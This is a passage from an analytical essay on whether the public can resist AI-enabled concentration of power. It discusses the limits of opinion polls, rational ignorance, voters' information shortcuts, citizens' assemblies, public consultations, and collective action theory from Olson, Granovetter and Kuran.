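A similar effect appears in questions about building data centres nearby. The Annenberg survey allowed a neutral answer, and 30% chose it, while 49% were opposed and 21% in favour. Fox's June poll, which reported almost no neutral answers, found 67% opposed and 32% in favour. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the surveys took place three months apart and Annenberg interviewed citizens while Fox interviewed registered voters. But among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in the Annenberg survey and 68% in the Fox poll. Removing the neutral option mostly made undecided people take sides in the same proportions as everyone else.

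Pollsters know several reasons for this. Many people would rather give an answer than admit that they have none. In a 1970s experiment, about a third of the Americans surveyed gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist. People also tend to agree with a statement when a stranger reads it to them, especially one about safety, which few people want to be against. And respondents can say they support safety standards without having to pay more for anything, vote against a candidate they otherwise like, or give up an evening.

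Polls that ask people to rate a list of goals have the same weakness, because people can call all of them important. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also said so about limiting harm to the environment and growing the economy. These goals may conflict, and the answers don't show which ones people would give up.

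Some poll questions do include a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards after hearing that these might slow development. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that when a May poll made 1,002 registered voters choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 80% chose protecting the public. These answers are better evidence of how much people care, but innovation is easy to give up. Few people would notice if a model were never released, while most would notice a higher tax or a lost job.

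Answers can also depend on who seems to be behind a policy. The other half of Verasight's sample, chosen at random, read the same stock proposal with Sanders's name attached. Support was 64%, five points lower, though the drop could be chance because each half had only about 840 people, giving each figure a margin of error of about four points. The name also seems to have made people's opinions stronger. Strong support rose from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%, while mild support fell from 48% to 40%.

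Annenberg's survey found a bigger contrast of the same kind. In it, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points, while 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a gap of 65 points. Annenberg stresses that the 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas it tested, and AI does divide the parties less than immigration does. But 65 points is still a very large gap, and voters in an election choose between named people.

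Trust in the government to regulate AI has shifted with the presidency. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, Pew's figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. If people's trust in a regulator depends on which party runs it, the current agreement that someone should regulate AI may not last once one party backs a specific bill and opponents pay for advertisements against it.

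None of this makes the agreement false. Polls by different organisations, with different samples and wordings, find majorities on the same side, and most also find Republicans on that side. A pessimist can plausibly argue that many people don't hold these views strongly, but not that the public likes what the companies are doing.

### How much people care

Salience is the weight an issue has when people decide how to vote or act. A question about AI alone can't measure it, because respondents don't have to weigh AI against other issues. In Fox's May poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails.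 If voters acted on these answers, candidates would take a serious risk by opposing regulation.

AI ranks much lower as a concern when people have to weigh it against other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey of 1,502 registered voters conducted that September. It was sponsored by a new organisation linked to Alex Bores, a Democrat who lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a top target of the AI industry. AI came last on a list of 13 issues. This result deserves more weight than the rest of the poll because it doesn't suit the sponsor, and sponsors usually publish results that do. Even so, the same respondents agreed across party lines that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI.

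AI ranked a little higher in earlier polls. Axios' *Poll* (2023) reports that regulating AI came eleventh of 15 priorities among 2,203 adults in October 2023, with 27% calling it a top priority. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 8,559 people in January, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. AI was about three-quarters of the way down both lists, which suggests that little changed in two years, although the lists differed and a rank depends heavily on what else is included. Blue Rose also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, even though it still ranked low.

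Even a ranking prompts people by listing AI as an option. The strictest test is an open question, in which people name their country's biggest problem themselves. Gallup asked such a question in 107 countries in 2025. Newsbomb's *Gallup* (2026), a Greek report on the results, says that an average of 23% named the economy, more than twice the share who named work, politics or security, the next most common answers. In low-income countries, 38% named either the economy or the cost of food and shelter, against 21% in high-income countries. People struggling to buy food, who are a large part of the world's population, have an obvious reason to worry about that before AI.

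In the United States, by contrast, about a third of people named politics and government as the top problem, a share that only Taiwan exceeded, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). Younger Americans were more likely to name economic problems. Many Americans' concern about how they are governed could make them receptive to a warning about concentrated power. But they may already have an explanation, usually the other party, and little attention left for a new one.

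Ordinary concerns also dominated the 2026 midterm campaign. *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) reports a July Pew survey of 3,554 adults in which most voters wanted to hear candidates talk about prices and affordability. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published days before the election, lists the economy, health care and the war in Iran as the leading priorities.

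Politicians' staff expected the same. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 93% chose inflation as one of the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% chose AI or data centres. Such staff advise lawmakers on which votes are risky, so whether or not they were right about voters, the legislators they advised would have felt little pressure to offend the AI industry.

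One likely reason for the low ranking is that most people don't yet feel that AI has harmed them. In Verasight's survey, 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their finances and 25% said they had made them worse, while 58% blamed Trump's policies for making them worse off. On jobs, 72% agreed that AI would reduce opportunities, but Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. Annenberg got 41% with a broader question, which asked employed people whether they were worried about losing their jobs or having their hours cut because of AI. By either measure, more people expect AI to harm workers in general than expect it to harm them personally.

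That may be changing, since Gallup's 27% was seven points higher than a year before. Rankings also make people choose between AI and the economy, so they can miss voters for whom AI is only part of the motive, and optimists are counting on those voters. A voter who loses a job to AI will probably tell a pollster that the economy is the problem. But that voter may never get angry at the AI companies, because there are many other people to blame for a lost job.

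### Whether people think they can do anything

Political efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand politics and change it through their actions. People with strong opinions but low efficacy tend not to take part in politics. None of the polls above measures efficacy directly, but several include questions about control, and the answers vary widely depending on what people might control.

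Most people feel in charge of their own devices. In Fox's June poll, 79% said that they control technology and 20% said that it controls them, the same result as nearly 30 years earlier. People were much less sure when Verasight asked about AI and the decisions that affect their lives, with 48% worried about losing control and 52% not worried. The worried share was similar among people over 65 (52%) and under 30 (49%). In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, which doesn't exist yet. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such AI and 58% opposed building it.

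People can feel in control of their phones and still feel powerless over the industry that makes them. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll carried by the Los Angeles Times, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is that self-driving trucks will replace him. Of AI he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is one man, and reporters choose quotations partly because they are vivid, but he illustrates how someone can fail at the fourth step for reasons other than ignorance or indifference.

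Many people also doubt that politicians will handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Even among people who identified with a party, about three in ten said that neither could handle it. Two-thirds of adults in the CBS poll thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the Little Tech Association's poll, nearly half trusted no institution, from small businesses to Congress, to manage AI.

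In surveys taken within weeks of each other, Annenberg found that 65% thought the government had done too little, and Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. At least some people must therefore want regulation from a government that they expect to do it badly. They may have given up, in which case their wish for regulation will never put pressure on anyone, or they may be angry, which can make people more likely to organise. Their low confidence could also be an accurate judgement of a government that has passed no AI law.

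In a 2023 poll reported by Axios, 44% of women and 23% of men said it was not even possible to regulate AI. This belief is a different obstacle from believing that the government won't try. The doubt was reasonable, since ChatGPT was less than a year old and no large country had yet shown that it could enforce such rules. If that belief were still common, polls showing support for regulation would overstate what people would fight for, because someone can support a law in principle while expecting it to fail.

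Verasight's experiment with Sanders's name doesn't show whether better information would help, since both groups read the same proposal and learned nothing about who controls AI. Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of participants a short, accurate account of how AI could concentrate power, and the other half a text on another subject. They could then offer everyone a chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator, and check again some months later. A change in opinion alone would add little, since most respondents already agree. It would be more useful to learn whether the account led more people to act, and whether it made some less likely to act by convincing them that it was too late.

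Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. Because party loyalties on this issue are weak, he thinks either party could gain by persuading voters that it has the right approach. If he is right, the public lacks confidence partly because politicians have offered little, and confidence could recover quickly if one of them offered more and delivered it.

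## Can ordinary people judge such questions well?

Even if a politician gave voters a real choice about who controls AI, the voters would still have to choose sensibly. Writers have disagreed for at least a century about whether voters can do this on complicated subjects. Most doubters argue that ordinary people have too little time and too little reason to learn what they would need to know, not that people are stupid.

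### The case for doubt

Walter Lippmann (1925), in *The Phantom Public*, compared the private citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row", who knows that the events on stage affect him but can't follow them. Lippmann, an American journalist who spent most of his time watching public affairs, admitted that he couldn't form a worthwhile opinion on every question, and he had never met a president or a professor of political science who could. He expected little from better schooling, because problems change faster than teachers can learn and teach them. For example, people who left school in the summer of 2022 did so before ChatGPT was released.

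So Lippmann gave the public a much smaller job. Officials and the people directly involved would run things most of the time, and the public would step in during a crisis by backing one side. Since it couldn't judge the details, it would look for rough signs of which side was willing to follow a workable rule and which wanted to impose its own will.

That role is modest, but it includes checking arbitrary power, which is what the pessimistic claim is about. However, Lippmann's public acts only in a crisis. When unaccountable power rules without provoking one, he wrote, "public opinion does not challenge it", and somebody else has to challenge it first. An AI-enabled power grab would provoke a crisis, though perhaps too late for the public to stop it, and gradual disempowerment might never provoke one.

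In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why voters have little reason to pay attention to politics. A single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes" (quoted on a blog by DBx, 2017). A voter who studies the issues therefore gets the same government as a neighbour who doesn't, so each leaves the studying to others.

Rational ignorance, the economists' term for staying uninformed because learning isn't worth the effort, describes selfish voters much better than public-spirited ones. Suppose the better policy is worth $50,000 to a voter, and her chance of deciding the election is one in ten million. If she cares only about herself, choosing correctly is worth half a cent to her (50,000 ÷ 10,000,000), which doesn't justify a minute's reading. But if the better policy is worth only $100 to each of 300 million citizens, and she values their gains as much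 as her own, the same vote is worth $3,000. Someone who believes that AI could put everyone under the control of a few people therefore has a good reason to study it.

In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013), a political science teacher objects that most people never calculate whether their vote is likely to be decisive, as the theory of rational ignorance assumes. The teacher had never taught a course in which more than one or two students had heard that their vote might not be decisive. This is only classroom experience, but it suggests that some people are uninformed because they don't know what they are missing. A voter who has never wondered who controls the most capable AI models won't look it up, however much the answer matters to her.

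Downs argued in his article *Economic Theory of Political Action* that either kind of ignorance helps people with money. Informing voters is expensive, and those who pay for it pass on only the facts that suit them, so they can mislead people without saying anything false. Downs also expected voters to judge a government more by its record, which they can observe, than by its promises. That is sensible for taxes or schools, but less helpful for a technology whose most worrying uses have no record yet.

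The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubted that voters can judge even a politician's record. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argued that most people choose a party because of the groups they belong to, such as a church or a class, and then adopt many of the party's opinions. Their most famous example of bad judgement is the response to shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. Achen and Bartels calculated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the beach counties that November as a result. If voters punish a president for shark attacks, they could easily blame the wrong people for harm caused by AI.

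The political scientists Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined more than a century of fatal shark attacks across the United States and found no consistent effect on elections. The argument about group loyalty has held up better. It would help explain why the parties differ only modestly on whether the government should regulate AI more, but greatly on whether Harris would have regulated it better than Trump.

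### Borrowing other people's knowledge

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), while acknowledging a debt to him. He compared governing to mending shoes, where the cobbler knows best how to make the repair but only the wearer knows where the shoe pinches. Experts who rule without hearing from the public, he argued, stop knowing which problems need fixing. He thought citizens had to judge what other people's research meant for their common life, without having to do the research themselves, and that nobody could say how well they would judge until open inquiry had replaced secrecy and propaganda.

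Dewey's last point makes his optimism hard to test, since no society has met the condition. His comparison also works better for some dangers than for others. A worker who loses her job to AI feels the pinch at once, but if a developer has trained a military AI system to secretly obey one politician, nobody feels it until that politician uses the system.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested how well people do when they rely on what others know. In November 1988, with insurance rates rising fast and the legislature unable to agree on anything, Californians voted on five rival insurance measures. Lupia (2004) puts total campaign spending at more than $80 million. Neither main party had backed any of the measures, so voters had to look to the sponsors rather than their party for guidance. A pre-election survey, the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, identified Proposition 100 as the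 trial lawyers' measure, 103 as that of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, and 104 and 106 as the insurance industry's.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed people who had just voted. He asked them which ballot measures contained which provisions, such as discounts for good drivers or a limit on lawyers' fees, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. He then compared voters who knew both with voters who knew only the industry's position and voters who knew neither.

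People who knew only what the industry wanted voted within three percentage points of the well-informed on every measure. People who knew neither what the industry wanted nor what the measures said were 8 to 49 points away, with the widest gap on Nader's measure. Knowing whom to oppose or support largely substituted for knowing what the measures said.

But Lupia's test of knowledge was easy. He gave credit for not ticking a wrong answer, so about half of people guessing at random would have counted as well informed. When the same answers are scored more strictly, voters who knew only the industry's position are 3 to 8 points from the well-informed, and voters who knew neither are 11 to 36 points away. The shortcut still helps a lot, though the votes match less closely. The study also can't show that the well-informed voted in their own interest, only that others voted like them.

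The insurance industry spent far more than anyone else and still lost. Its plan for no-fault insurance got 25.3% of the vote, while Nader's measure got 51.1% and was the only one of the five that passed (Los Angeles Times, *State Election Returns*).

A voter who can't explain how a language model works can use the same method by finding out which companies are paying for the campaign against a bill. But the method works only under certain conditions.

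The shortcut of judging a law by who supports or opposes it works only if voters can see who is behind each campaign. Even in 1988, insurers passed some of their money through groups that looked like consumer organisations. The shortcut also works only if companies in the industry are on the same side. If one AI company funds the campaign for a law and its main rival funds the campaign against it, a voter who distrusts AI companies learns nothing from either company's position. She would need to know how the two companies' interests differ, which is the kind of detail the shortcut was supposed to let her skip.

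Voters also have to trust whoever gives the advice. When Californians voted in 2008 on parental notification for abortion and on same-sex marriage, endorsements persuaded people only if they trusted the endorser, and facts had a limited effect. If people start asking AI assistants how to vote, as in Hadshar's story about the merger, the advice may come from the companies under discussion.

All of this assumes a public decision. When a company and a government department sign a confidential contract, there is no ballot, no campaign, and no consumer advocate whose position people could copy.

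### Citizens with time to think

The citizen Lippmann describes is busy with a job and children and has not been briefed on the issues. Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to change those conditions. They choose a few dozen or a few hundred people by lot, balance the group by age, sex and similar traits, and give members time to question experts and discuss the subject before making recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but organisers survey the members before and after the discussion to see how their opinions change.

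International Policy Digest's *Can Democracy Survive AI?* defends this approach by comparing it to medicine. The public can help decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks without knowing how it is made, and the article recommends that governments let citizens judge AI in the same way. The comparison makes AI seem somewhat easier to judge than it is, because people who discuss a drug usually have trial results, whereas nobody has run a trial of what happens when a few companies control most of the AI in an economy.

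The clearest case of a government acting on such advice comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 its Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to about 200,000 phone numbers. From those who volunteered, it chose about 450 people who together resembled the population. They spent a day online, in groups of about ten, discussing deceptive content made with AI, including fraudulent advertisements that used famous people's faces. Large majorities wanted online platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for money lost to fraud.

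In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed both duties on advertising platforms. It's hard to know how much the 450 people contributed, because Taiwan had already tightened its rules on fraudulent investment advertising in 2023, and the minister who organised the poll was sympathetic. But they recommended a real limit on powerful companies, and it became law within four months.

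A Belgian citizens' panel on AI met too late to change the AI Act, the European Union's principal law on the subject, because negotiators had settled the law's main contents in December 2023. Belgium chose 60 residents by lot to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. They heard from experts and wrote a common vision, which called for AI that serves people and stays under human control. The government presented it as a contribution to the Union's priorities for the following five years.

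Companies have organised deliberation too. Meta paid for two deliberative polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first, in October 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The second, a year later, involved about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In the first poll, more participants thought AI had a positive effect after the discussions than before. In both polls, most participants accepted AI assistants that remember earlier conversations, as long as companies tell users.

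Participants did not turn against AI when given time and information, and they attached sensible conditions to what they accepted. But Meta chose the subject, and it asked how assistants should behave, not whether Meta should own them. The Belgian and Taiwanese organisers didn't ask directly about concentration of power either, so there is still no good evidence of what citizens would say about it after several days of study.

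Another limitation is that almost nobody attends an assembly. In Taiwan, 450 people learned from a day of discussion, out of a population of about 23 million. An assembly can still help people who did not attend if they use its verdict as a shortcut, as Californians used Nader's name. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country remove its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. But Irish voters already had strong views about abortion, and few people have strong views about who should control AI.

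### Consultations that anyone can join

Governments more often publish a document and invite everyone to comment. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined who took part in three such consultations on AI, in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and how officials responded.

| Country | Dates | Submissions | Largest group among published submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | February–March 2024 | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
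| Colombia | January–February 2024 | 73 | Academics, 57.5% |
| Australia | June–August 2023 | 510 | Individuals, 36% |

The American consultation concerned open model weights, the files that let anyone download an AI model and run it. This bears on who controls AI, because a model that anyone can run is harder for one company to control. But the agency running the consultation asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which seemed to confuse many people. It advertised the consultation mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and an official notice. About a third of the individuals who responded were anonymous, and they strongly favoured open models.

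Colombia gave people just over a week to comment. Its ministry published a draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the invitation, and one participant complained that it was hard to find. Australia made the most effort, with two months for comments, a virtual town hall for 345 people, and several smaller meetings. Australia's consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to take part.

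Officials in all three countries acknowledged the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno rated none of the governments as responsive. The American agency's report did not show how comments had influenced it. Colombia's ministry said that comments had improved its plan, but the final version had the same structure as the draft and was published six days after the consultation closed. Australia explained what it had heard and set up a temporary expert group, which operated until September 2024, to design safeguards.

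Their rating seems a little harsh on Australia, where at least one measure followed from the comments. It also measures whether officials showed that they had listened, not whether people got what they wanted. The American agency advised against immediate restrictions on open models, as many commenters had hoped, but readers of its report can't tell whether the comments made any difference.

Who took part matters more than how few they were. A balanced group of 450 people chosen by lot can represent a country better than 510 volunteers can. Volunteers tend to be specialists, companies and people who already follow the subject, so a consultation mostly shows what interested people think and little about how well an ordinary person would judge the same question with time and help.

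### What laypeople can judge

Aaronson and Moreno want governments to teach people more about AI before asking for their views, so what governments teach will matter. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, examined four official frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four concentrate on using AI well and checking its answers. They give no substantial attention to how people could take part in governing AI, so a student could follow any of them and still not know who can overrule an AI company. Lund and Teel blame the interests of the institutions that write such courses, which they say are typically the same ones that build AI. That explanation fits these four frameworks badly, since none comes from an AI company.

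People can judge whether to trust an AI company without learning how a model works. Jurors decide every day whether a witness has a reason to lie, and citizens can ask similar questions about an AI company, such as what it gains from a proposal and whether it lets outsiders inspect its systems. They will need specialists to search a model for hidden loyalties, but they can judge whether those specialists are independent of the company.

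Citizens can also judge what limits they want, because that depends largely on values. A computer scientist knows more than a truck driver about training a model, but has no special authority on how much power the model's owner should have over truck drivers. Laypeople are less able to turn a limit into a detailed law. Most people in a poll can support taking half of the AI companies' stock without knowing how that would affect investment, and an assembly would need expert help to find out.

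Nobody is good at judging when a shift of power becomes irreversible. A government might buy AI systems from one company for its tax office, then its police, and finally its army. After each purchase it could still change its mind, but doing so would get harder each time, and no measurement shows when it becomes too hard. Past cases are little help because no state has ever been able to run without its people's work. The researchers who gave dates almost seventy years apart for nearly the same event are unlikely to agree on when a shift of power becomes irreversible.

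Citizens can avoid some of this difficulty by setting limits in advance. The US Constitution allows a president to be elected only twice, so voters don't have to notice when a president has become too entrenched to remove. A law could require a government to keep at least two suppliers for its most important AI systems, whether or not anyone thinks the current supplier is dangerous. But people would have to want such a rule before they felt threatened, which Lippmann thought unlikely. Americans added the two-term limit in 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections. If a concentration of power could not be undone, a limit adopted after the first case would come too late.

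## Why is it hard for a large public to organise against a small group?

A law requiring a government to keep two AI suppliers would protect everyone, but someone would first have to campaign for it. Organising is the fourth of the six steps, and people who have managed the first three can still fail at it.

In the 1890s the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued that an organised minority will inevitably dominate an unorganised majority. He wrote that a hundred men who act together will beat a thousand who don't, because the hundred can deal with the thousand one by one. He thought the minority was organised because it was small, since a hundred people can reach an understanding more easily than a thousand.

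Particular ruling minorities do lose power. In *On the Ruling Class*, Mosca (1939) observed that ruling classes decline when the services they provide stop being important. The Venetian nobility declined when its members no longer commanded the galleys or spent their lives trading and fighting at sea. By this test AI companies are rising, because the economy depends more on their products each year. But the newcomers who replace a declining class soon form a new ruling minority, so the majority still doesn't rule.

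Seventy years later, the American economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for why a thousand people fail to organise even when nobody is stopping them.

### Why people leave the work to others

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a group won't necessarily act on a shared interest just because its members act on their individual interests. Most earlier writers had assumed that it would. Olson started from the idea of a public good, which he defined as anything that a group can't feasibly keep from some of its members once others have it. A law that limits the power of AI companies is a public good in this sense, since it protects people who did nothing to get it passed as much as those who campaigned for it.

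Suppose ten million people would gain from a law that limits a small group's power. If the campaign for it succeeds without one of them, she gets the law without contributing. If the campaign is going to fail, her contribution will almost certainly not save it. Either way, she does better by staying at home. The others are in the same position, so the campaign may never start, although all of them would be better off if they all joined in.

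Organising a large public against a small group is a collective action problem, and people who enjoy the result without helping are free riders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but if no one cooperates, they are all worse off than if everyone had.

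Olson compared the free rider to a firm in a competitive market. All the firms in an industry would gain if they produced less and the price rose. But a single firm that cut its output would lose sales without moving the price, so every firm keeps producing and profits fall. Each firm has the same reason not to help pay for the industry's lobbyist.

One objection to Olson's argument is that a member might keep contributing for fear that others would follow her if she stopped. Olson replied that in a large group nobody notices when one person stops, so nobody else changes plans. A more serious objection is that people also act from loyalty and belief. Olson replied that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through donations, even though a state can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the need for law and order.

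The comparison with the state is weaker than he wanted, because a campaign costs far less than running a country. Americans gave almost $600 billion to charity in 2024, according to the *Giving USA* report, and a tiny fraction of that would pay for any campaign on AI. People clearly do give to causes that don't benefit them personally, but a campaign on AI would have to compete with every other cause for that money.

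### Why a few companies don't have this problem

The reasoning changes when one member would receive a large enough share of the gain. Suppose the goal is worth V to the whole group and costs C to achieve, and one member would receive a fraction F of V. That member gains from paying the entire cost whenever F × V is greater than C.

For example, a $1 million lobbying campaign might secure weak regulation worth $100 million a year to each of five companies. Any one of them would gladly pay for the whole campaign. The public would lose the same total, $500 million a year, but split among ten million people, that is only $50 each, so no individual would pay $1 million to prevent it.

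Olson called a group like the five companies privileged and a group like the ten million latent. Groups in between, where nobody would pay for everything but people would notice who wasn't helping, may or may not organise. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone, and getting people to agree becomes harder.

Small groups have trouble cooperating too. They usually spend less on a shared goal than would be best for the group, and the largest member pays more than its share. A leading AI company may therefore pay for lobbying that also helps its competitors. AI companies also disagree on some questions, such as whether to let people download their models, and may lobby against one another on those.

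Some large groups do organise, including trade unions and associations of doctors and farmers. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors suffer. The closed shop that delighted Russell's gardener was a penalty of this kind. An association can also attract members with benefits that outsiders don't get, then use their dues to lobby. Olson thought most large lobbies owed their strength to activities other than lobbying, and that their political success was a by-product.

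If he was right, existing organisations are better placed to resist AI companies than new ones. A union already has members who joined over pay, and it can spend some of their dues on AI issues. An organisation that exists only to prevent concentration of power can offer its members very little that non-members wouldn't also get.

Shareholders in large companies face a similar problem. They have the legal power to dismiss managers who run a company for their own benefit, but a typical shareholder owns too little to make the effort worthwhile. Olson noted that most attempts to remove managers come from people who want the managers' jobs. The plan to put half of the AI companies' stock into a public fund could have the same weakness. Each American's share would be too small to make it worthwhile to monitor the fund's managers, and real control could pass to whoever appointed them.

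The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed much of this in the eighteenth century. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that the project will collapse if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand people would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. His solution was government, whose officials have their own reasons to serve a large part of the public. Government can provide harbours and armies this way, but it helps much less when the officials are the danger, as they would be in many AI-enabled power grabs.

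### What one person's effort is worth

Concern for others can give people a reason to campaign, just as it can give voters a reason to study the issues. Suppose ten million people each lose $50 a year because a few companies control a market. One of them spends an evening on a campaign to end those losses, which costs her $20 in time and travel and has a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome. Her own expected gain is only $0.000005 a year (50 ÷ 10,000,000), but the expected gain to all ten million people is $50 a year, more than the evening costs her.

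If she values other people's losses at a tenth of her own, each of the ten million losses counts as $5 to her, and together they count as $50 million. A one in ten million chance of preventing them is then worth $5 to her, which justifies signing a petition but not an evening's work.

Suppose a new development will cost each of a town's 5,000 residents $400 a year, and a resident who spends an evening opposing it has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping it. If she cares about a neighbour's loss a tenth as much as her own, she values her neighbours' losses over a year at about $200,000, so a one in 1,000 chance of preventing them is worth about $200 to her. That is ten times the $20 at which she values her evening. A purely selfish resident would stay at home, because the same chance of saving her own $400 is worth only 40 cents.

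The town loses $2 million a year in total, against $500 million in the national case, but a resident has forty times as much reason to act. This is partly because each resident loses eight times as much, and partly because she has a better chance of changing the outcome. In the national case, a person's chance is one divided by the population, so in a larger population she could help more people but is proportionally less likely to succeed. In the town, a resident's chance is five times one divided by the town's population, perhaps because thirty people at a council meeting can change a councillor's mind.

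So people organise more easily against harms that are local and visible than against harms spread thinly over a whole country. The ballots on data centres are the closest real cases to the invented town. A company that replaces most of the workers at one site also imposes a large loss on people who know one another. Gradual disempowerment would be more like the national case, because each person would lose a little influence at a time and there would be no obvious meeting where they could object.

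The national result depends heavily on the numbers, however. If the woman valued strangers' losses at 40% of her own, the evening would be worth exactly the $20 it cost. If she valued them at only a tenth, but winning prevented the loss for ten years, her return would be $50. Campaigners can therefore change this calculation by persuading people that a loss will be large or that it will last.

### Why movements take people by surprise

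The example treats one person's chance of success as fixed, but it depends on how many others have joined. So does the risk, because the police are less likely to arrest any one person in a large crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) described each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

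His best-known example has 100 people standing in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0, who will riot alone, breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, and it ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter therefore warned that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

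The effect also occurs in less tidy crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, all drawn at random from the same population, whose average threshold was 25. In about a quarter of the crowds nearly everyone joined in, while the others stalled.

They then gave each person a small chance of acting out of character, by joining too early or dropping out. This made large crowds more predictable. Everyone joined within 25 rounds in crowds of 100 and within 10 rounds in crowds of 1,000, while groups of 10 remained hard to predict. In a large crowd, someone is more likely to act on impulse and fill a gap like the one in Granovetter's square. Impulsive behaviour also started some movements that nobody would otherwise have begun.

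This suggests that size can help a public as well as hinder it, but the simulation makes organising look too easy. Under Macy and Evtushenko's formula, a person who would normally wait for 25% of the crowd to act still has about a 0.7% chance of acting in any round when nobody else has. That is around seven people in a crowd of 1,000, but in a country the size of the United States it would be about two million people taking to the streets on impulse. Real people also see mostly what their friends and neighbours do, so a movement can stop at the edge of a social circle.

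In "Now Out of Never" (1991), an article on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people often hide their real opinions in public. A person who hates a government may still praise it because honesty is dangerous. As others speak out, honesty becomes safer, until that person would rather join them than keep lying. Because so many people hide their views, neither the government nor its opponents can tell how close the country is to an uprising. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, 76% of East Germans in one survey said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

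A quiet public may therefore be content, or people may be waiting for someone else to act first. We can't tell which from silence alone, and activists who assume that everyone secretly agrees with them can explain away any failure.

Kuran's theory fits American opinion about AI rather badly, because people freely tell pollsters that they want more control over it. Published polls should even make people more willing to join a campaign, since they show each person that others agree. When people are this open about their views, the problem is the one Olson described, and perhaps few people think an evening of their time would change anything.

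The theory fits people who work inside AI companies much better. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it had never taken anyone's equity. While the terms were in force, an outsider could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for approval. People who work inside AI companies would probably be among the first to notice a secret shift of power, so their silence matters more than most people's.

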